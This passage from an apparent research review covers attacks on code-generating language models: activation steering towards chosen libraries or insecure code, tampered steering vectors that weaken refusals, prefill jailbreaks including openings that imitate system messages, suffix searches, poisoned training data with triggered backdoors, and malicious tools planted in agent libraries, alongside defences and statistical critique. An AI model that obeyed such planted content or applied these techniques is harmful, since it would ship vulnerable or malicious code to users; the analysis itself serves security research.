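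The vectors often still worked when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite. They were most effective for PyTorch, TensorFlow, Python, STL and NumPy, and less reliable for Boost, Seaborn and CuPy. They overrode the prompt most strongly in Qwen, but their effect there also varied most between targets.

Rahman and colleagues show the rates before and after steering only in bar charts. The library tests used about 50 prompts each, so a measured rate of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 63%. The near-total control in CodeGemma is well outside that range, but smaller differences between models or libraries may be due to chance.

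It is also unclear how many of the steered programs ran correctly, because the judge only checked which library or language the model had used. When the researchers raised the steering strength α from 1 to 4.5 for CodeGemma on the charting pair, the target appeared more often, but beyond a moderate strength the output became repetitive or incomplete.

Changing a single weight seems to be less dependable. To steer scientific code towards a chosen programming language, Sharma and Raman first altered the most active weight associated with C++. This generalised poorly across prompt styles and model sizes, so they switched to a small set of directions and a trained program that chooses among them.

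### A direction for secure and insecure code

An attacker may want the model to write code with a weakness rather than code that uses a particular library. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) built a security vector from 50 pairs of vulnerable and corrected Python snippets. Each prompt showed both snippets in a pair as options A and B, and they compared the model's activations after the secure answer with those after the insecure one. Adding the vector to the activations should make the generated code safer, and subtracting it should make the code less safe.

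They then steered six models on 91 programming tasks from CodeGuard+, a benchmark with unit tests, and checked the results with two static analysers. In the table, the share of programs that worked but were insecure is the share that worked minus the share that worked and were also secure.

| Model | Working and secure: unsteered | Steered towards secure | Working but insecure: unsteered | Steered towards insecure |
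|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 33.0% | 34.9% | 19.9% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 49.7% | 52.9% | 26.2% | 25.8% |
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 44.2% | 48.7% | 29.0% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 16B (2024) | 52.8% | 60.3% | 27.5% | 33.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B (2023) | 42.1% | 48.2% | 26.0% | 23.3% |
| StarCoder2-7B (2024) | 45.5% | 46.4% | 27.5% | 33.4% |

Steering towards secure code helped every model, by four percentage points on average. Steering towards insecure code raised the share of programs an attacker would want by 2.7 points on average, but did not help the attacker on three of the six models. This effect is small compared with those of the backdoors and planted comments described earlier, although Wendlinger and colleagues used a fixed strength of 1 with little tuning, and their vector covered security in general instead of one CWE class.

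They also report that models are easier to steer towards vulnerable code than towards secure code, based on multiple-choice prompts where the model only had to pick A or B. For whole programs, the result depends on the measure. Among distinct programs that compiled, steering towards insecure code lowered the secure share by 4.7 points on average, while steering towards secure code raised it by 2.7. When the programs must also work, steering towards secure code has the larger effect.

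A vector can also lower the quality of code in general. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* describes an activation direction associated with code that passes its tests. Subtracting it lowered the pass rate on short Python problems by up to 12.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and 11.7% for the 7B version (both 2024). Adding it raised the rate by up to 15.6% and 11.0%, respectively.

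### Making generated code safer

Steering was most useful as a defence where other methods kept the model from writing working code. On CodeGuard+, CodeLlama-7B wrote working and secure programs 48.2% of the time with the security vector, compared with 25.5% when fine-tuned with SafeCoder. StarCoder2-7B did so 46.4% of the time with steering, but only 13.7% with a comment asking for secure code, because it then often wrote nothing but comments.

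On Llama-3.1-8B, constrained decoding, which forces the output to include or avoid certain code while the model writes, did better than steering, with 59.2% against 52.9%. Combining the two reached 61.6%. The published comparison with SafeCoder on Mistral-7B is unreliable because the row for steered Mistral has the same figures as unsteered CodeLlama elsewhere in the paper.

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, got larger gains by steering attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. For each weakness, they switched off 256 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one at a time, to find those that most affected the model's preference for safe over vulnerable code. They then added a safety vector to the outputs of the most influential heads. On its own, this vector often damaged the program.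 For code injection, it lowered the share of vulnerable outputs from 51.0% to 33.3%, but it also lowered the share of correct outputs from 25.5% to 9.8%.

Their method, DuoSteer, therefore adds a second vector for correctness, built from pairs of safe programs of which only one does its job:

z′ = z + α_s · v_safe/σ + α_c · v_correct/σ

Each vector goes only to the heads that matter most for its purpose, so most steered heads receive just one vector. Dividing by σ expresses the strength in standard deviations of the activations. The table shows the results before and after steering for the Llama model and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct.

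| Weakness | Llama: vulnerable | Llama: correct | Qwen: vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% | 28.6% → 25.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% | 27.5% → 2.0% |
| Code injection | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% | 23.5% → 11.8% |
| Poor certificate checks | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% | 19.6% → 19.6% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7% → 0% | 58.8% → 94.1% | 35.3% → 11.8% |

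For Llama, the share of vulnerable outputs fell by 26 percentage points on average, and the share of correct outputs rose by 7.5. These figures are optimistic because Yan and Yao chose the best settings for each weakness using the test questions themselves. With settings chosen on separate data, the method still improved the combined score for safety and correctness on four of the five weaknesses. The result for unsafe deserialization comes from only 51 questions, so even with zero vulnerable outputs, the true rate could be as high as 7%.

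CodeQL labelled the pairs that produced the safety vector and also scored the final code. Part of the gain could therefore come from code that is still vulnerable but that CodeQL no longer flags. Testing the code with a different analyser or actual exploits would be fairer.

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates* (2025) reported smaller gains with an earlier method, which raised the security ratio of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 8.9% and its HumanEval pass rate by 2.1%. Yan and Yao warn that reversing their safety vector could in principle make a model write more vulnerable code, so this kind of defence also gives a malicious operator a starting point.

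### Distributing or running a steered model

Rahman and colleagues studied how to control models for legitimate purposes, such as getting a model to use the library a project needs. But their results imply that a company could make a hosted assistant favour the company's own library without retraining the model or leaving any trace in the prompt, and users would not be able to inspect the activations.

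Someone who distributes a model could build the change into the download. Adding the same vector at every step is equivalent to adding a constant, or bias, to a layer's output, so the distributor only needs to store a few thousand extra numbers. A related edit removes a direction d from the activations instead of adding one. The blog post *Shipping a Behaviour Change in 20 Kilobytes* explains that this is the same as changing the weight matrix W that produced them:

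W′ = (I − α·d·dᵀ) · W

I is the identity matrix and d has length 1. The edited model runs without special software, and the user sees only an ordinary set of parameters.

Unlike a backdoor, a constant vector has no trigger, so it affects every request. Anyone who gave the same neutral prompts to the original and modified models could notice the change in library choices.

These experiments targeted only established libraries. The method needs prompts that make the model represent the target clearly, and it was less reliable for CuPy and Boost. A package name that an attacker has just invented might be even harder to target, and the library results don't show whether a vector could make a model spell it exactly. Steering is more likely to be used to favour one vendor's products than to install malware, especially since an operator who wants a malicious import can just add it to the finished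 code.

### Vectors built from tampered examples

The user may also apply a harmful vector without knowing it. llama.cpp, a popular program for running open-weight models, can load a downloaded vector with a single option, and people share them on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone can tamper with the example texts used to make a vector so that it also weakens the model's refusals.

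The attacker publishes 20 pairs of texts for a harmless purpose, such as answering in Spanish, together with the vector computed from them and a recommended strength. Before publishing, the attacker runs a search based on the greedy token method, which replaces about 6% of the words, mostly with near-synonyms (for example, "short" with "concise"). Each swap turns the vector slightly towards a direction that suppresses refusal. The user can recompute the vector from the texts and confirm that it matches, but this doesn't reveal the attack because the texts themselves have been altered.

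The researchers tested vectors for four harmless purposes on each of two 2024 models, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the tampered vectors, the models complied with 20% to 55% of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with the clean vectors. The advertised behaviour changed by at most 11 points. A language model that screened the tampered texts for signs of harm or manipulation flagged only 1.8% of them.

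A user who knows the direction r that suppresses refusal can remove it from a suspicious vector:

v′ = v − (v·r)·r

Here r has length 1. This removed about 82% of the increase in successful attacks on average and barely affected the advertised behaviour.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues did not test other targets, so we don't know whether this would work for code. An attacker could conceivably tamper in the same way with a vector advertised as enforcing a coding style, so that it steers a model towards insecure code. But even the vector that Wendlinger and colleagues built for security alone had a modest effect when reversed, and a tampered vector would only partly point in that direction. The defence might also be harder, because a user would have to know which weakness or library to look for before removing its direction.

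### Writing the first words of the answer

Given a request x, someone who prefills the answer writes its first k tokens ŷ₁ … ŷₖ and the model continues:

yₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ)

Attackers use prefilling to get past refusals for the same reason that the GCG jailbreaks targeted the opening of an answer.

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), the largest study of the method, tested 23 kinds of opening across 50 models. It used 179 requests for clearly dangerous information, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with five versions of each opening for every request. An answer counted as a success only if two separate judging models both rated it substantially helpful to an attacker.

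With the single best kind of opening, success rates ranged from 74% for GLM-4.7 to over 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Instruct, all released in 2025. Qwen3-Next Thinking was more resistant. When a request counted as successful if any of the 115 openings worked, the rate was close to 100% for nearly all models and 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Repeated attempts explain some of this, since DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests when the researchers made each request 115 times without prefilling.

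The success rate depended heavily on the wording of the opening. A generic agreement to help succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across six recent models. Agreement that named the requested topic reached 47.1%, and an imitation of an internal system message reached 73.7%. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, an opening that imitated the model's own safety reasoning succeeded 54.8% of the time, 22.4 percentage points more than the best general-purpose opening.

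Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones. Success rates were similar across sizes within the Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS families, and among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models the larger ones were more vulnerable. However, this comparison used the any-of-115 rate, which counts a success if any of 115 attempts works. Most models come close to 100% on that measure, which could hide real differences between sizes.

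### From refused requests to chosen code

Struppek and colleagues measured whether a model gives an answer it would normally refuse, so their success rates aren't estimates of how often prefilling would produce a line of code an attacker has chosen.

The measurement would also have to change. If the supplied opening already contains "import polars", the targeted generation rate will be 100% whatever the model does. A useful test would check whether the rest of the program uses polars or, when the first line is insecure, whether the model repairs it. Alternatively, the opening could stop just before the target.

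Prefilling probably works well for code. Models often fail to recover from a forced opening even when their safety training encourages them to refuse, and no comparable training discourages them from using an unusual library. Code completion also works by continuing the text before the cursor, so a comment directly above the line to be written, as in the INSEC attack, acts much like a prefilled opening.

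Forcing the opening can also make the answer worse. With GPT-OSS-120B, openings placed in the reasoning mostly failed, but leaving the reasoning empty and prefilling the final answer worked almost every time. The model's score on a set of maths problems, normally 96.2%, then fell by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. Qwen3-Next kept its reasoning stage, and its score fell little or not at all with most openings. Programming often needs similar reasoning, so an attacker who skips the reasoning stage might get the chosen import in a program that doesn't run.

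A developer, like the operator, can prefill answers if their tool sends requests to one of the several services that accept prefilled text. A distributor could also add the opening words of an answer to an open-weight model's chat template, and a user who checks only the parameters might overlook them.

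## Do model size and model family predict susceptibility?

Neither model size nor model family predicts susceptibility well across all attacks. Larger models have generally resisted optimised suffixes better. But in poisoning experiments they learned the attacker's behaviour somewhat faster, though the difference for code could be due to chance. Rankings of models from different families changed with the benchmark even when the attack stayed the same.

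Larger models were not clearly more or less susceptible to plain instructions or prefilled answers, either across the ten models that Munir and colleagues tested or within the families that Struppek and colleagues tested. Attempts to make a model use a named package are a partial exception, because the largest of the three Qwen2.5-Coder models that Liu and colleagues tested adopted the attacker's package most often on all four question sets.

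### Three models and two judges

The claim that larger models resist optimised text comes mostly from jailbreak research. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the greedy token search on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct (2024), Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (2024) and GPT-OSS-20B (2025). They used AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and 100 GPT-4o-written requests for harmful scripts such as ransomware. They ran each attack with ten random seeds.

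One judge counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The other, GPT-4o, decided whether the answer helped with something harmful. The refusal-phrase judge didn't work for GPT-OSS-20B, which rarely uses such phrases in its reasoning.

| Requests | Judge | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | No refusal phrase | 93.3% | 68.7% | Not usable |
| AdvBench | GPT-4o | 62.6% | 39.9% | 4.0% |
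| Harmful scripts | No refusal phrase | 92.7% | 80.6% | Not usable |
| Harmful scripts | GPT-4o | 66.1% | 63.4% | 12.3% |

The refusal-phrase judge gave rates 17 to 31 percentage points higher than GPT-4o did. The choice of judge also affects the apparent size trend. On requests for scripts, Qwen is 12 points more vulnerable than Llama according to the refusal-phrase judge, but only 2.7 points according to GPT-4o, which is less than the variation between runs. Under GPT-4o's stricter judgments, the whole decline on coding requests comes from GPT-OSS-20B.

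A modified search gave similarly mixed results. On Llama and AdvBench, it scored better than the original search with the refusal-phrase judge (73.6%) but slightly worse with GPT-4o as the judge (37.8%). Both differences are small enough to be noise.

Tan and colleagues conclude that models of every size are more vulnerable to coding requests than to ordinary harmful requests. GPT-4o's verdicts support this, but the gap for Qwen is small and reverses under the other judge. They suggest that models are worse at recognising harmful intent in a coding task. The coding prompts were explicit requests for malware, so the results measure refusal rather than steering.

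The larger problem is that the three models come from three families. Suppose each family has its own level of vulnerability, a, and size adds an effect b for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters N, in billions:

success rate = a_family + b · log₁₀ N

Three measurements cannot determine four unknowns (three values of a and one of b). With the GPT-4o verdicts on AdvBench, a size effect of zero fits exactly if the family levels are 62.6, 39.9 and 4.0. An effect of −20 points per tenfold increase in size also fits exactly, with levels of 56.6, 39.9 and 30.0. An effect of +3 points, which would mean larger models are easier to attack, fits exactly with levels of 63.5, 39.9 and 0.1. More runs on the same three models would not help distinguish between these explanations.

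The largest model may also look safer than it is because the search was fairly short. Tan and colleagues used 200 rounds of 100 candidates to save computing time, and a larger model may need a longer search. They attribute the decline to larger models having a more complicated loss, with more places for the search to get stuck, but they did not test this explanation.

### Several sizes of one family

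Comparing sizes within a family removes much of this confusion. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) reports that attacks with 20-token suffixes succeeded less often as size increased in the Gemma 3 family (2025). The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, became incoherent after the search. Its success rate means little because the researchers judged success by looking for set phrases, which can count nonsense as a successful attack.

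*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) takes the attacker's effort into account by measuring how quickly success grew as the attacker used more computing power. It tested the greedy token search on several sizes of Pythia (2023), a family of general base models. On four tasks, including spotting spam and classifying film reviews, extra computing power generally raised the success rate less against larger models. On two others, matching passwords and comparing word lengths, size made almost no difference. How much a larger size protects a model therefore seems to depend on the task, even within one family.

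Results for suffixes moved between models are harder to interpret. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes suffixes optimised on Qwen3-4B (2025), then used unchanged on other models. Some suffixes targeted a single task, while others were universal, meaning they had to work across tasks.

| Target model | Single-task suffix | Universal suffix |
|---|---|---|
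| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The drop from 4B to 32B doesn't measure size alone, because the search used the 4B model's parameters but not the 32B model's. The comparison between 32B and 235B is fairer, since the search used neither model. That sevenfold increase in size left the single-task rate almost unchanged and lowered the universal rate by 6.4 percentage points. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks, so that drop is uncertain.

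Model family made a much larger difference than size. Universal suffixes kept about half to three quarters of their success on the other Qwen3 models but mostly failed outside the family, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 7.7%, the main exception. From these results, an attacker could predict which models a suffix is likely to transfer to, but not which family would best withstand a search aimed directly at it.

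Little evidence compares model sizes within a family when the attacker wants a chosen piece of code, and what exists points slightly the opposite way from the jailbreak results. TPIA succeeded 82.0% of the time on CodeGemma-2b and 86.6% on CodeGemma-7b. Two sizes can't establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume the jailbreak results apply to code completion.

### Larger models and poisoned fine-tuning data

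The best evidence on size and poisoning comes from *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), in which Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. The models came from eight series: two generations each of Gemma and Qwen, three of Llama, and Yi 1.5. Each series had at least two clearly different sizes, which allowed comparison within families.

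The researchers built three datasets. One mixed passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests, and another mixed the same kind of passages with hostile answers about Joe Biden. Only the third involved code. It paired requests for help with a web app with secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and with code vulnerable to cross-site scripting if the prompt gave 2025.

Every dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned. The researchers trained low-rank adapters for five passes through the data. After each pass, they scored the model's behaviour on held-out prompts and subtracted the score it had before training.

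To estimate the effect of size, Bowen and colleagues fitted a regression:

learned score = α_series + γ_rate + β · log N

The term α gives each series its own level, and γ does the same for each poisoning rate. The size effect β therefore comes from differences between models in the same series. A comparison of three models from three families can't separate the effect of size from that of family in this way. The table shows the results after five passes. The last column converts β to the change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a model ten times as large, assuming the logarithm is natural.

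| Dataset | β | Standard error | p-value | Change for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

Larger models learned more from the same poisoned data on the first two tasks. On the code task, the estimated effect of size was also positive, but the 95% confidence interval for a tenfold increase in model size is about −0.02 to 0.13, which includes zero. The p-value was above 0.05 after every pass, with a low of 0.056 after the second.

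Gemma 2 was an apparent exception, as its larger versions learned less from the poisoned data than its smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues singled out this series because it looked unusual. After adjusting for that selection, they put the probability of a reversed trend at 92% or more for harmful answers and political bias, the two tasks without code. For the code backdoor, the probability ranged from 36% to 75% depending on the pass and was 64% at the end, so it is unclear whether the trend reverses on that task.

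Without Gemma 2, the size effect on the code task becomes statistically significant after every pass but the first. This helps show how much the result depends on one family, but it's weak evidence for a general rule, because dropping a series after seeing that it goes against the trend will usually strengthen the trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2's training, in which smaller models learned from a larger one, might explain the reversal. They also note that its 2B version was more vulnerable than other models of that size, so the small model may be the unusual one.

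The scores reflect both how readily a model misbehaves and how convincingly it can do so. A larger model can therefore score higher because it writes better answers, which may account for some of the size effect, especially on the harmful requests.

In other backdoor experiments, susceptibility did not vary consistently with model size. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned four GPT models through OpenAI's service. Most did not learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well at a poisoning rate of 2%. When Tran and colleagues used coding style as the trigger, a 14B model was harder to poison than 7B and 70B models. In an earlier study of Tk-Instruct models by Wan and colleagues, the two larger models learned to misclassify text far more often than the smallest, but the largest was the least affected by a second attack.

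### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Developers usually train larger models on more data, which might dilute the attacker's contribution. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

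The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the text's perplexity. An increase of more than 50 indicated visibly damaged text, and all the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents ended with an increase above 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table gives the corresponding figures for the smallest and largest models.

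| | 600M model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed if the share had to stay at 0.0035% | 250 | About 5,400 |

The larger model learned the backdoor even though the proportion of poisoned documents in its training data was about 22 times lower than in the smaller model's. If success had depended on that proportion, the attacker would have needed more than 5,000 extra poisoned documents for the larger model.

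Bowen and colleagues' experiment on 24 models tests whether a larger model learns more from a given dataset, since all the models saw the same data. They describe their attacks by the poisoned share, but every dataset had 5,000 examples, so the number of poisoned examples rose with the share, from 25 to 100. Souly and colleagues held that number fixed while the model and the clean data grew together, which tests whether an attacker needs more poisoned examples as developers build larger models.

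Confusing the number of poisoned examples with their share of the training data can be very misleading. The fine-tuning experiment used as few as 25 poisoned examples, a tenth of the 250 documents used in pretraining. But those 25 examples made up 0.5% of the fine-tuning data, about 3,100 times the poisoned share of the 13B model's training data. To poison 0.5% of that model's training text, an attacker would need about 770,000 documents of the same length as the original 250.

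The two results are compatible, but the pretraining experiment doesn't show that larger models learn more from each poisoned document. Souly and colleagues argue that if extra clean data dilutes the poison even slightly, a larger model must learn faster to compensate. But they also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. If clean data has almost no effect, larger models have little dilution to compensate for. The measure may also have missed differences in strength, since every model was far above the threshold.

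It is still only a hypothesis that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough for code models. The pretraining attacks aimed to make models produce gibberish or, in further experiments on Pythia, switch from English to German. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. But the code-summary models that Wang and colleagues poisoned with 20 examples lost the backdoor as the clean data grew, possibly because 20 was close to the minimum those models needed.

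Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger datasets give an attacker more places to insert the same number of documents. This is reasonable for pretraining, the stage they studied. However, they did not test whether the backdoors survive later instruction tuning, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that made models switch languages. The finished assistant could therefore be harder to poison than these base models.

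### Rankings that change with the tasks

Attacks on coding agents show that a ranking of models can be unreliable. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write small tools, store them in a library and use earlier tools as examples for new ones. The attacker adds eight tools with hidden malicious code to a library of 232 harmless ones. Comments and code structure around the malicious part make it look like required infrastructure. The attack succeeds if the agent copies this pattern into a new tool and stores that tool, so the attack's success rate is close to a targeted generation rate.

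The study tested six open-weight models from six developers on 153 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported on GitHub. It also tested versions of the planted tools that had the same code but names and descriptions rewritten to fit three kinds of task, using the 85 tasks that matched.

| Model | Total parameters | General descriptions | Descriptions fitted to the task |
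|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-Small-2 | 22B | 37.3% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31B | 23.5% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 80B | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 20.3% | 35.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 230B | 20.3% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 41.8% | 55.3% |

Model size doesn't explain which models are most susceptible. With general descriptions, the rank correlation between size and success rate is about −0.06. The largest model had the highest rate, but one of the smallest came second. The models do differ in susceptibility, since the 95% interval for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (34% to 50%) doesn't overlap with those for the two models with the lowest rates (15% to 27%). The top three are too close to rank confidently.

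The order changed on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 41.8% to 24.6%, while MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 20.3% to 30.7%. DeepSeek went from about 22 percentage points above MiniMax to six below. SWE-bench Pro had 114 tasks, so the six-point gap could be chance, but the 28-point swing is too large to dismiss as chance.

Wu, Shi and colleagues attribute the change to vocabulary. The agent finds example tools by comparing their descriptions with the task, and the planted tools resembled helpers for testing and inspecting Python code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the pattern on 84% of tasks from pytest, a testing tool, but on none from SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library. On SWE-bench Pro, planted descriptions about configuration files worked 46.4% of the time because the tasks used the same technical terms. Descriptions about text patterns worked only 28.9% of the time, close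 to the general attack's rate, because the tasks described text-pattern problems in business language.

Vocabulary affects success in two ways, which the researchers separate in a formula:

success rate = P(a planted tool is retrieved) · P(the model copies it | it is retrieved)

Multiplying DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retrieval rate by its copying rate gives an overall rate of 41.8% on Verified (78.4% × 53.3%) and 24.6% on Pro (67.5% × 36.4%). If only retrieval had changed, the overall rate would have fallen to about 36%, so most of the drop came from less frequent copying.

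The models' ranking changed between benchmarks, so a model's position on one is poor evidence of its position on another. Retrieval can't explain the change, because a separate program chose the examples and showed every model the same ones. Either the new vocabulary or some other difference between the benchmarks must have affected some models' copying more than others', but the experiment doesn't show which.

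The choice of tasks affects the rate even within one benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was 25.8% over all 500 Verified tasks but 41.8% on the 153 that the researchers selected for involving programming tools. That 16-point difference is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst of the six models.

The ranking also depends on what counts as harm. In a longer test, the researchers removed the planted tools after the first round and let the agents continue with the tools they had written. After five rounds, Qwen3-Coder-Next still copied the malicious pattern on 68% of tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had copied it most often at first but dropped back to its baseline immediately. Qwen had written general tools that kept appearing as examples for unrelated tasks.

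### What a fair comparison needs

To measure the effect of size, researchers should compare several sizes of one family that had similar training. Pythia comes close, because its developers trained every size on the same data, but its models are old and not specialised for code. Qwen2.5-Coder (2024) is more relevant and comes in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Comparisons within a family can still be misleading if the smaller models learned from a larger one, as in Gemma 2. Mixture-of-experts models have both a total and an active parameter count, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Four of the six models in *EVOMAL* are mixture-of-experts models, so a study should report both counts.

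The attack effort also has to be equal, which can mean the same number of search rounds or the same amount of computing. Each round of a gradient search takes computing roughly in proportion to the model's size, so a round on a 32B model takes about 64 times as much as one on a 0.5B model, and equal computing allows far fewer rounds against the larger model. Measuring success at several levels of effort is more informative than reporting one figure, because it can show whether a large model resists the attack or only takes longer to break. Researchers also need to run the search separately on each model, because reusing an attack found on another model measures transfer instead.

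Baselines should come from the same tasks without the attack, because the model with the highest raw rate may not be the one the attack changed most. In *EVOMAL*, the control used the same tools without the malicious code or the text that encouraged copying. Qwen3-Coder-Next's rate rose the most over this control, by 32.0 percentage points, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest raw rate.

When a small model can't do many of the tasks, counting those failures can also make it look less vulnerable than it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small model writes a working program for 30 of 100 tasks and a large one for 90. Under attack, 24 of the small model's working programs and 54 of the large model's contain the target. The large model looks more than twice as vulnerable when all tasks are counted, at 54% against 24%, but the small model is more vulnerable when only working programs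 are counted, at 80% against 60%.

The rate per task measures how much working malicious code an attacker would get, while the rate among working programs comes closer to measuring how easily the model can be steered. Comparing model sizes by the rate among working programs is still unfair if the 30 tasks the small model can do are the easiest. A better test would use only tasks that every size solves without an attack and count how often the target appears in a program that still works. Checking that the program works matters in practice, since in the rule-file experiment with packages, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B imported the attacker's package in 35% of tasks but produced a running program that imported it in only 16%.

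The number of tasks limits what such a comparison can detect. For an 80% chance of finding a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about:

n = 7.84 · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A study needs about 384 tasks per model to distinguish a 40% attack success rate from a 50% one. With 153 tasks per model, it can reliably detect differences of about 16 points around these rates. A paired analysis may need fewer tasks if both models attempt the same ones.

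A comparison of families needs models of similar size and age, each using its own chat template and all running in the same agent. It also needs more than one benchmark, with results reported separately. If one family has a lower attack success rate on every benchmark and under several attacks, it would be fair to call it more resistant. If the ranking keeps changing, an average would hide those changes, which are the most useful part of the result.

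### Open-weight models of 2026

Studies of planted packages, copied tools and misleading names included open-weight models released in 2026, but the studies described so far of optimised suffixes, poisoned data and activation steering did not.

| Attack | Open-weight models of 2026 tested | Newest tested otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Package replacement in a rule file | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-4.7-Flash, Hy3-Preview, Nemotron-3-Super | |
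| Malicious code in a tool library | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, MiniMax-M2.7, Qwen3-Coder-Next | |
| Misleading names in code | Qwen-3.5-27B | |
| Gradient-based suffixes | None | Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-20B (2025) |
| Poisoned training data | None | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (2025) |
| Activation steering towards chosen code | None | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (2024) |

Written instructions to produce insecure code are almost as poorly covered. The newest models Munir and colleagues measured were from 2025, and they gave only one example with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Lunghi and colleagues measured how often DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote insecure programs without an attacker, but not how much an attack would raise that rate.

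None of these studies tested two sizes of a 2026 model family against the same attack. DeepSeek-V4 comes closest, but its Flash version was tested against the package attack and its Pro version against the tool-library attack. Gemma 4 31B was tested against both. It imported the attacker's package in 87.4% of the relevant tasks and copied the malicious tool in 23.5%, so the same model can look very easy or fairly hard to steer, depending on the attack.

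## Why are some models and targets easier to steer than others?

Researchers have proposed five main explanations, but most of the evidence for them is indirect. The best tested is that models can recognise a weakness and still write code that contains it. Researchers tested this by altering the internal signals involved, which changed the code the models wrote. The most common explanation, that models can't distinguish an attacker's sentence from the user's, is probably part of the cause, but it can't be all of it, because planted comments hardly affect models that are reviewing code.

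### Text without a marked author

Munir and colleagues argue that models treat a planted comment as a request because nothing in the context window marks who wrote it. If so, moving a malicious sentence from an imported file into the user's own request should barely change how often the model obeys it. Training the model to tell imported files from user requests should make it obey the sentence less often in the file but not in the request. Munir and colleagues tested neither prediction, since their comments were always in the file that the prompt told the model to complete.

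Three training methods try to create a boundary between trusted instructions and other text. The instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, teaches a model to defer to the more privileged source of instructions. StruQ (2025) retrains a model to treat the prompt and the data as separate channels. SecAlign (2025) uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, to make it more resistant to injected instructions.

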